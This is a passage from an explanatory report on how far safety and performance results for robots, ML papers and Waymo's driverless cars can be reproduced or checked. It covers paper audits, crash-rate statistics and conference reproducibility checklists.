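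*ArmnetBench* has no collision label. Researchers could add one by watching the released videos, which would give collision rates for seven policies on 12 tasks without any new robot time. They could not recover contact forces, because the recorded data include positions but not forces. The benchmark also has no tests of how the arms behave close to a person.

RoboArena's scoring could favour less safe policies. Evaluators sometimes gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one because it moved more quickly or confidently, and a faster arm does more damage in a collision. Screening also removes some unsafe behaviour before the comparisons begin. A trained evaluator tries each new policy, ready to intervene, and only policies that pass enter the pool. This is a sensible way to protect the robots, but it leaves the policies that failed out of the ranking.

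All of these tests used ordinary policies, with no safety method under evaluation. A natural candidate for replication on hardware is a *control barrier filter*, which changes a policy's action when it would bring the robot too close to danger. The designer defines a quantity $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from a person minus half a metre. The filter then picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

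$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a person standing 0.7 metres away, $h$ is 0.2 metres, so the arm may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted speed.

If the measurements and the model of the robot's movement are exact, and a suitable action always exists, the arm never crosses the boundary. On physical robots, however, sensor readings arrive late. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a person walking towards the arm at 1.5 metres per second moves 30 centimetres before the filter reacts, which is more than the margin. This problem would not appear in a simulator with instant, exact distances, and a second laboratory with slower cameras might get a worse result from the same code.

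A team repeating an experiment also needs to know what result to expect. Shithil and Liu's USB experiment, described at the start, is one of the few hardware safety results with enough figures to calculate this. Their filter had 15 ± 4 unsafe events per session and the rival had 35 ± 3. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the two laboratories' conditions are equivalent, the average of three new sessions should fall between about 1 and 29 events with the first filter and between about 25 and 45 with the rival. A second team could get nearly twice as many unsafe events as the original team and still agree with its result. Because the ranges barely overlap, repeating the experiment would be a reasonable way to test which filter is safer, but it would be a poor check on the number of unsafe events reported for each.

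## Audits of papers, code releases and large replication campaigns

Each retest described so far covered a method, benchmark or robot that somebody had a reason to examine, so these retests cannot show how often an ordinary paper's results hold up. An audit applies the same check to many papers. The audits below cover AI research in general and include very few robots. The most recent ones relied on AI agents, which are language models that can read files, write code and run it.

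### Thirty highly cited papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited empirical AI papers, spending up to 40 working hours on each. They started with the ten most cited from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, but dropped eight of the 30 because repeating them would have required new data or special hardware. The team used the original code if it had been shared, and wrote its own from the paper's description if only the data were available.

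| What the authors had shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team therefore reproduced, at least in part, 86% of the papers with shared code and 33% of the others. Both rates are very uncertain because there were so few papers. The 95% interval is 42% to almost 100% for papers with shared code and 12% to 62% for the others, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference. Researchers who share code may also be more careful, so the code may not explain the whole gap.

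A paper counts as "fully reproduced" if every experiment the team finished agreed with it, even if the team did not finish them all. The team finished every experiment for only three of the 22 papers. One paper counts as fully reproduced although the team finished only one of its ten experiments.

Problems with data hindered reproduction more than untidy code did. The team failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose online dataset did not match the one in the paper, or any of the four that did not explain how they divided the data between training and testing. Poorly documented or incomplete code made little difference, provided the team could read it. In simulated robotics, the test layouts and the simulator version play much the same role as a dataset, and Jiang and colleagues' test with new block positions showed how far a score can fall when the layouts change.

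The team reproduced all four papers that had not specified their random seeds. This is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, where a different seed can reverse a conclusion.

Gundersen and colleagues did not contact the original authors. In an earlier study they cite, Raff reimplemented the methods of 255 machine learning papers, and his success rate rose from 63.5% to 84% after he contacted the authors. They also cite three attempts to run other people's shared code, which worked for only 25%, 26% and 32% of the selected studies. The 86% is probably so much higher because it includes partial successes and comes from famous papers.

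### Matching papers to their code

Reading code takes far fewer resources than running it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, present AuditOwl, a tool that reads code automatically. An agent looks for the code behind each result in a paper and notes where the two disagree. AuditOwl then tries to refute each finding in a separate pass, to remove false alarms. For about half of the findings, the agent also writes a short program as a check.

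An audit using AuditOwl covered 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 87 had released code. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in these 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most concerned missing code or a mismatch between what the paper describes and what the code does. AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers.

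The other 92% are not necessarily wrong, because one missing script for one table is enough to exclude a paper whose numbers are all correct. Even when the right script is included, a full run may not produce the published number.

Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers, and judged 2 incorrect and another 10 trivial. AuditOwl therefore raises few false alarms, but checking its findings does not measure how many problems it misses.

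Other automated auditors miss a lot. A Stanford presentation, *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, reports a best result of 46.7% on SciCoQA, a set of 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a much better result in *ReproRepo*. They collected the problems that users had reported on GitHub for 1,149 papers. According to the abstract, the best of four agents named at least one problem related to a user's complaint for about 90% of the papers, without running any code.

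The two results are compatible because *ReproRepo* requires only one match per paper. An agent that finds each problem 47% of the time will find at least one of four independent problems 92% of the time. *ReproRepo* also found that agents were good at identifying a problem's general area but less good at locating it exactly. An agent's report is therefore useful for deciding where to look, but a report of no problems is weak evidence that the code is sound.

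### Running the code behind 168 selected papers

In July 2026, SAI, which Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago co-founded, published an audit of all 168 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for oral presentation that year, out of 23,918 submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, SAI's software reads a paper, downloads its code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper's claims.

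Of the 168 papers, 104 had released code. SAI completed 105 reproductions, one more than the number of papers with code, and the article does not explain the difference. More than 40% of the paper's claims held up in 34 of the reproductions, and more than 80% held up in 8. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%.

These scores combine claims that failed with claims that SAI did not manage to test. When SAI left out experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware, the median score rose to between 42% and 50%. Cost is one obstacle, as SAI estimated that rerunning the median paper in full would cost about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for one of them.

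Much of the gap between SAI's results and the far higher 86% reported by Gundersen and colleagues comes from different ways of counting. Gundersen and colleagues published enough detail to score the papers they tested roughly as SAI did, by the share of all experiments that reproduced, with unfinished ones counted as failures. Scored this way, the seven papers with shared code get 0%, 10%, 22%, 25%, 38%, 50% and 86%. The median is 25%, slightly below SAI's, and only one paper exceeds 80%.

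Excluding unfinished experiments widens the gap between the two sets. The median for the seven older papers is then 100%, compared with SAI's 42% to 50%. The gap could mean that recent papers are less reliable, that a person with 40 hours repairs broken code better than SAI's software did, or that famous papers are unusually sound.

The usual causes of failure were code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies and results that did not match. Four papers relied on models that had since gone offline, so nobody can repeat them exactly. SAI also found discrepancies that would mislead a reader even if the code ran. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released checkpoint 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as much. Another paper had a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its code included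 neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

### A public campaign on 2,226 papers

Hugging Face ran a much larger and looser campaign on papers from the same conference, which it describes in *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). From 15 July to 2 August 2026, anyone could pick an ICML paper, direct a coding agent to reproduce it and publish a logbook of the experiments. An automated judge then gave a verdict on each claim.

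According to a summary of Abid's Hugging Face blog post, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

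These categories overlap. "At least one" is also easy to meet, for both favorable and unfavorable results, because papers averaged about three logbooks each and each logbook covered about five claims. The 11% for conflicting results probably understates how often teams disagree, since only papers with more than one team could have a conflict.

The word "verified" covers several kinds of check. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the agents, told them to attempt an independent reproduction if the authors had released no code. The rules in Hugging Face (2026) also let participants claim a full reproduction after replacing an expensive commercial model with a similar open one, as long as the model was not the paper's own contribution. By the definitions given at the start, some of the verified claims are therefore reproductions and others are replications.

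### Small budgets and a single judge

Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, or $15,000 in total. That is less than two full reruns would cost at SAI's median, although participants could also use their own computers. The judge had a separate category, "toy", for tests at a much reduced scale. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper on how language models process long texts by giving ten maths problems to a different, commercial model. The model solved three, but this result is not evidence for or against the paper's method. JIghomena expected only toy-scale points for the test.

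Short tests can also give false reassurance. Abid's summary mentions claims whose counterexamples appeared only in long experiments. A short robot safety test can likewise miss a hazard that develops slowly, such as a loosening gripper.

The scoring encouraged speed. Participants earned two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a toy-scale test and none for an inconclusive result. Because both verdicts earned the same points, participants had no reason to favour or attack a paper, but they could score faster by choosing claims that were quick to test. The top two participants published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days. The logbooks of the winner, Tang, include mathematical results that can be checked on an ordinary processor, such as equations from a reinforcement learning paper that held to machine precision.

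These totals come from an informal recount that a commenter posted under a message from ProCreations, the runner-up. By this recount, a single language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook, and it marked 405 claims as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The commenter explained how one conflict arose, over a paper's mathematical statement about a parameter that could be as high as 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 at 60 network sizes and found that the statement failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three sizes and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion. If the recount is right, a verdict applies only to the evidence in one logbook and does not settle whether the paper is correct.

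Hugging Face's staff checked the prizewinners' logbooks. Authors confirmed several of the reported faults and began correcting their papers. These faults included a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the loss functions in the theory and the code. But reviewers disproved some of the claimed falsifications, and Abid's summary doesn't include the number, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 510 papers with a falsified or contested claim have a real fault.

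A judge's mistakes are easier to find if the evidence is kept. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system that saves the command and raw output of every attempt, and any change the agent made to the code. A second agent reviews the first agent's judgement and records the reason for each correction. The audited paper's authors can reply and revise their code, so they can explain a missing file before anyone counts it as a failure.

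### Where robotics papers drop out

General audits tend to exclude robotics papers before the checking starts. Gundersen and colleagues left out studies that needed special hardware. That is reasonable for a team without the equipment, but the same rule would remove most physical robot experiments from any sample.

Volunteers have not filled the gap. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), an annual event for studies that retest published work, accepted 16 papers for its track at NeurIPS in December 2026 and gave AuditOwl its best paper award. None of the 16 titles mentions robots. The one on reinforcement learning re-examines FairDICE, a method that learns from a fixed dataset and tries to balance several goals fairly, rather than keep a robot's safety cost under a limit. Two of the original studies were each retested by two teams, so volunteers sometimes repeat each other's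 checks. But because volunteers choose what to study, their results can't give a failure rate for the field.

SAI's set included robotics. SAIL's *icml 2026* (2026), a list of papers from Stanford's AI laboratory, shows that ICML selected *RoboMME*, a benchmark of memory in robot policies, for oral presentation. The news article on SAI's audit gives no separate result for *RoboMME*, and Abid's summary of the Hugging Face campaign gives none for robotics or safe reinforcement learning. The overall percentages from both campaigns are therefore weak evidence about the reproducibility of embodied safety papers.

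### What carries over to simulated safety results

An auditor can treat a safe reinforcement learning paper that uses only a simulator like any other machine learning paper. There is no obvious reason why its code would be more complete than average, and earlier sections described discrepancies of the kind AuditOwl looks for. Tomilin and colleagues apparently tested Sauté with a discount factor of 0.99 where its inventors had used 1. Zhang and colleagues' paper lists the same violation rate under two different tasks. An agent could flag either discrepancy by reading, without training a policy. Missing files, AuditOwl's other common finding, also limited Jiang and colleagues' audit of robot manipulation benchmarks.

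Some simulated safety results are very cheap to rerun, whereas most of the ICML papers in SAI's audit would have cost thousands of dollars each to rerun at full scale. If a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, Hugging Face's $20 credit would pay for about 30 of CRAX's 13-minute arm-reaching runs, enough for a test with 20 seeds. A campaign limited to fast simulators could therefore rerun many safety results at full scale.

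Such a campaign would need many seeds. Suppose a method's true average cost is 20 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 15 between seeds. If two agents train one policy each, each has a 37% chance of seeing a cost over the limit, and they will disagree about 47% of the time. With ten seeds each, they will still disagree about 25% of the time. An automated judge would record these cases as conflicts between teams even though both had done the work correctly.

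The score would also need to treat safety claims separately. SAI's published score is the share of a paper's claims that reproduce. If a paper makes nine claims about reward and speed and one about staying under the cost limit, it can still score 90% when the safety claim fails.

### What an agent can check without the robot

For a hardware result, an agent can check everything between the robot's recordings and the published number. In Shithil and Liu's USB experiment, the agent could read the code that counts unsafe events, compare it with the paper's definition and recalculate the averages from session logs, if the team released them. It could also review videos for scoring mistakes. In a check by hand, Cowling found errors, but too few to change the main findings.

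A hardware safety claim depends on questions that an agent cannot answer from the code alone. The agent cannot check how hard the arm pressed on the motherboard unless a sensor recorded the force, or whether a slightly different connector would have doubled the number of unsafe events. It also cannot run another session to see whether the first three were lucky.

Remote access removes part of this limit. An agent could submit a policy to Armnet's public robot cell and get 20 real trials without owning an arm. But the cell has its own cameras and arms and a single button-pressing task, so the trials would test the policy in a new setting rather than repeat the original experiment. A safety filter designed for a different arm might not run there.

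Auditors would also have to decide how to count claims they cannot test. Suppose they can test a paper's simulation claims but not its robot claims, and each kind makes up half the total. If untested claims count as failures, the paper can score at most 50%, however careful the work was. If auditors leave them out, the paper can score 100% even though no one has checked whether the robot is safe.

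## Crash records of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the only kind of embodied AI whose safety claims are based on large-scale everyday use. Outsiders cannot rerun the software, but US operators must report their crashes to the federal government. One operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate.

### How a crash-rate comparison works

The independent study behind the two crash rates quoted at the start, 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, is by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*. All three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. They built their comparison as follows:

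1. *Define a crash.* They counted incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these from 2021 to 2024.
2. *Count the miles.* By Waymo's figures, the cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.
3. *Choose a human benchmark.* They took police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years and left out freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. Human drivers had 900,509 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles.
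4. *Divide one rate by the other.*

$$\frac{64/50}{900{,}509/222{,}000} = \frac{1.28}{4.06} \approx 0.32$$

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. The usual 95% interval multiplies and divides the ratio by

$$e^{\,1.96\sqrt{1/64\,+\,1/900{,}509}} \approx 1.28,$$

which gives 0.25 to 0.40, or a reduction of 60% to 75%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 64 Waymo crashes, so more human data would not narrow the interval.

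The human and driverless rates must both count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a driverless fleet's vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look 80% worse.

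The overall human rate also doesn't account for how Waymo's miles were split among the four cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it is compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate.

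### Waymo's own figures

Waymo says it avoided 841 injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

Waymo's data page gives more detail for the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026.

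| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

The last row compares about three Waymo crashes with an expected 50. Three is a small count, but the gap is so large that the interval for the reduction still runs from roughly 82% to 99%. However, Waymo includes a crash in this row only if a police report confirms its severity, and marks cases without a report as unknown. Three more confirmed crashes would lower the reduction to 88%.

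The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 340, and 73 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 139. Waymo has less control over front-to-rear crashes because its cars are usually the ones hit from behind. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, another vehicle hit the Waymo in 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes between two vehicles.

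The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. An earlier paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Waymo researchers also developed the human benchmarks, in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. Peer reviewers give the methods and benchmarks some scrutiny, but they do not normally repeat the analysis.

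### What outsiders can check

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. At first, companies had to report almost any contact, however minor. The second amendment, which took effect in May 2023, introduced a five-day reporting deadline for less serious crashes and changed the definition of when the automation counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

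The third amendment, in force since June 2025, made larger changes. It added a minimum level of property damage for less severe crashes and ended most duplicate reporting by several companies, according to a 2026 NHTSA notice. A fall in reports after that date would therefore not by itself show safer driving. Injury and airbag crashes remain reportable, so Waymo's main measures should be less sensitive to the change.

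Waymo's downloads list each crash's federal report number and outcome categories. Other files give Waymo's mileage in each city and its distribution within the city. Waymo (2025) links to older versions of the data in its release notes. An outsider can therefore look up a crash, check how Waymo classified it and recalculate the published rates.

Companies do not have to report their mileage, though. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies don't, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless crashes at Cruise, a former competitor, that might have been reported to the police, but had no comparable mileage from which to calculate a rate. The public evidence therefore mostly describes the one company that chose to release its mileage, and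 a company with a poor record has less reason to release its own.

### Repeating the count

Teoh and colleagues had to make many decisions to get from federal reports to 64 driverless Waymo crashes. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded about a quarter of the incidents because they were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened under manual driving. They judged that 159 of the remaining 736 were at least possibly serious enough for someone to call the police. These 159 included the 64 Waymo crashes.

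Whether a crash was reportable is a subjective judgement, but the reports allow a partial check. They record police involvement in 16% of the crashes judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the clearly reportable ones.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) repeated this step with a language model and written rules. On a comparable set of crashes, the model classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, the reduction would fall from 68% to 61%. This difference matters, but it is far too small to reverse the result.

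Both studies relied on descriptions written by the companies, and these descriptions often leave things out. In 7.5% of the injury crashes Jang examined, the description didn't mention the injury recorded elsewhere in the report. The wording can also shape a reader's view of what happened. Contact data showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 when using the descriptions.

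Jang also compared types of crash, which doesn't require mileage data and so can include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This fits Waymo's results by crash type, though a comparison of shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

According to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own peer-reviewed work. The IIHS study supports the direction and rough size of the effect, but it is not fully independent because it uses Waymo's mileage and some of the same crashes.

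### Human crashes that nobody reports

Critics and defenders of comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers agree that human drivers fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo therefore divides human drivers' police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. The estimate is national, and underreporting may differ between cities.

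Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.91 to about 2.66 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 73%. Waymo also points to airbag crashes, which show an 82% reduction without any correction.

Insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on a police report. A Waymo study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts the study's finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models, so the lack of newer safety features in older human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

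### Which roads and which drivers

Crash rates vary between districts, so a citywide average may be the wrong benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives mainly in the busiest areas. Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drove. Teoh and colleagues used crash rates for whole urban areas, without this weighting or a correction for unreported crashes. The table compares the two human benchmarks in injury crashes per million miles.

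| City | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo | Waymo's benchmark divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 2.03 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.42 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.35 | 2.4 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 7.25 | 5.7 |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, which is enough to explain the difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, a factor of almost four remains, probably in large part because crashes are more frequent in the dense city than across the wider urban area. The two studies also cover different periods. Both still found large reductions in injury crashes in San Francisco, 76% by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% by Waymo's, but the first figure comes from only about five Waymo crashes, and the second depends heavily on the adjustment.

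Neither benchmark accounts for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo acknowledges this limit and says it is looking for better data.

Another objection is that the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted, is too easy to beat. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, including minor ones, and Uber drivers had 15.5. Two other estimates for human ride-hailing were 36.2 and 50.5. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 9% to 72% lower, depending on the estimate, but it had driven only about a million miles. Waymo replies that comparison with the general population shows the effect on current road safety, and that no public source gives verifiable crash and mileage data for professional drivers.

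Empty cars also affect the injury figures. About half the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and argues that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is similar, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

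### Software that changes during the count

Waymo updates its software regularly, but its headline figure combines all the miles since driverless service began. Waymo says that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons, and that researchers who study automatic braking also pool different versions of those systems. The figure mostly reflects recent software, since Waymo drove about 80% of the 271 million miles after the end of 2024.

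A crash rate averaged over many miles can hide a bad software update. If one version doubled the rate of injury crashes for five million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to the total of about 185. Yearly figures can also mislead. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but these rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, so chance could explain the drop.

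### Too few miles for fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements, or about 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, they would have about six in 271 million miles. A fleet with half the risk would average about three, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Reliably detecting a halved risk would take roughly a billion miles.

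Waymo cites simulations based on real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These tests can show how the software handles known dangers, but not whether it would make fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

### The RAVE checklist

Many of these disputes concern choices that a study should explain. In the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, universities and insurers make 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). The checklist labels its detailed items "required" or "recommended", but following it is voluntary.

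Researchers should use the same crash definitions, units and driving conditions for the driverless and human data. If they cannot remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the driverless system look less safe. They should also report statistical uncertainty and describe the fleet, dates, roads and data sources.

Several recommendations limit what a study can claim. A reduction in minor crashes does not imply an equal reduction in deaths, and results for one company do not apply to another. Researchers should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50%, while an increase of the same size from 750,000 to a million cuts it by 25%.

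The checklist's main requirement for reproducibility is that someone with the same data could repeat every step of the analysis. It doesn't require researchers to publish the data, so a study can follow the checklist without letting outsiders check the result.

### Recomputing a result without rerunning the system

Outsiders can recalculate the crash count from federal reports and the human benchmark from police and road-use records. They have to trust Waymo's mileage figure, but only a very large error in it would reverse the conclusion. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate in the IIHS study only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

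Nobody outside Waymo can run the software from those years for another 50 million miles on the road to see whether there would again be about 64 crashes. Waymo drove that far between the end of March and the end of June 2026, but with newer software.

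## What to publish so that a safety result can be checked

Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes, but robotics researchers have no comparable duty. What they release depends on the rules of the conference or journal and on how much they are willing to share.

### What conferences and journals ask for

In 2019, NeurIPS began requiring authors to submit a reproducibility checklist with every paper. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme, which also encouraged authors to release code and invited volunteers to retest the results of accepted papers.

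NeurIPS (2026) still requires a checklist, which now has 16 questions. Four of them bear directly on safety results:

- *Code and data*: did the authors include the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce the main results, including the baselines?
- *Settings*: did they report the training settings and how they chose them?
- *Error bars*: which source of variation do the error bars capture, and are they standard deviations or standard errors?
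- *Computing*: how much did each run need, and did the whole project use more than the published experiments did, for example on failed ones?

NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without its checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they justify it. Its examples of acceptable reasons include proprietary code and error bars that would take too much computing. If an experiment needs a robot, authors may submit code that nobody else can run. The checklist has no questions about the number of robot trials, the starting positions or how often an operator stepped in.

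The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) puts more weight on physical evidence. In its *Instruction for Reviewers*, CoRL asks reviewers to value real-robot results highly and to check that the Limitations section, required since 2025, discusses failure modes honestly. CoRL's *Instruction for Authors* for 2026 allows an appendix, which reviewers need not read, and a video of up to three minutes. Twenty robot trials of 30 seconds each last ten minutes, so a video at normal speed can show only some of them.

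The International Conference on Robotics and Automation screens accepted papers for AI-generated text and invented references, according to its *Final Paper Submission Instructions*. This may catch careless writing, but it doesn't check whether a reported collision count is correct.

ACM, the computing society whose definitions appeared earlier, awards badges to papers instead of asking authors questions. sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for computer systems conferences, and OOPSLA, a programming conference, describe four of them:

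- *Artifacts Available*: the authors have put their materials in a permanent public archive. Nobody has to evaluate the materials.
- *Functional*: evaluators found the materials documented, consistent, complete and possible to run.
- *Reusable*: the materials are also good enough for other researchers to build on.
- *Results Reproduced*: a different team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' materials.

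For the last badge, evaluators try to get results consistent with the paper's main claims on the same or a comparable set-up, as sysartifacts' *Available Badges* explains. They could do this easily for a simulated safety result, but they would need a suitable robot for a hardware result. A robotics paper can carry an "Available" badge even if no evaluator has run its code, so readers should check which badge it has.

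Robotics has its own format, the reproducible article or *R-article*. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2015) proposed four parts: a full description of the experiment, the data, the code and the identity of the hardware. The magazine launched the format in September 2017 and invited independent researchers to publish short articles on their attempts to replicate the results, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2018). Reviewers also assess the original article for reproducibility under the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's guidelines. Bonsignorio, in *The Importance of Research Reproducibility in Robotics*, describes replication by other researchers as a second stage of review. The R-article suits hardware safety claims best of these formats because authors must also document the robot.

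### Whether the rules change what authors do

More authors released code after conferences asked them to. Fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018. In 2019 the organisers wrote that they expected code but did not require it, and the share rose to 74.4%. Pineau and colleagues also report that at ICML 2019, which strongly encouraged code, 36% of papers had code at submission and 67% had it in the final version.

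Neither comparison isolates the effect of the policy, because code sharing may have been growing more common anyway and the final-version figures cover only accepted papers. Some further support comes from medicine, where a review cited by Pineau and colleagues found more complete reporting on 22 items with CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. But a complete report can still be wrong, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the NeurIPS programme improved the quality of papers.

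Compliance is also hard to verify. About 40% of authors said at submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. For the rest, either the code was missing or no reviewer noticed it. Reviewers reported in 5,298 survey responses that code was available, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had been useful. Authors marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36% of papers, although only 9% of papers had theory as their main subject.

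Stricter rules don't help much if nobody enforces them. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a 2006 study of an economics journal that required authors to share their data. They report that only 68 of 266 articles had the required archive entry and the researchers could replicate only 14 of 62 empirical studies.

Conferences mostly let reviewers decide whether to make such checks. ECCV, a computer vision conference, tells its 2026 reviewers that they may check submitted code but don't have to. NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in the guidelines for its Evaluations & Datasets track, it only invites reviewers to use the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial in which a language model checked authors' checklist answers for 234 papers.

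### Planning a robot test that others can judge

Releasing more data cannot fix a badly planned test. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) explains how to plan a test well and report it. Most of its advice is about task success, but it applies equally to collisions.

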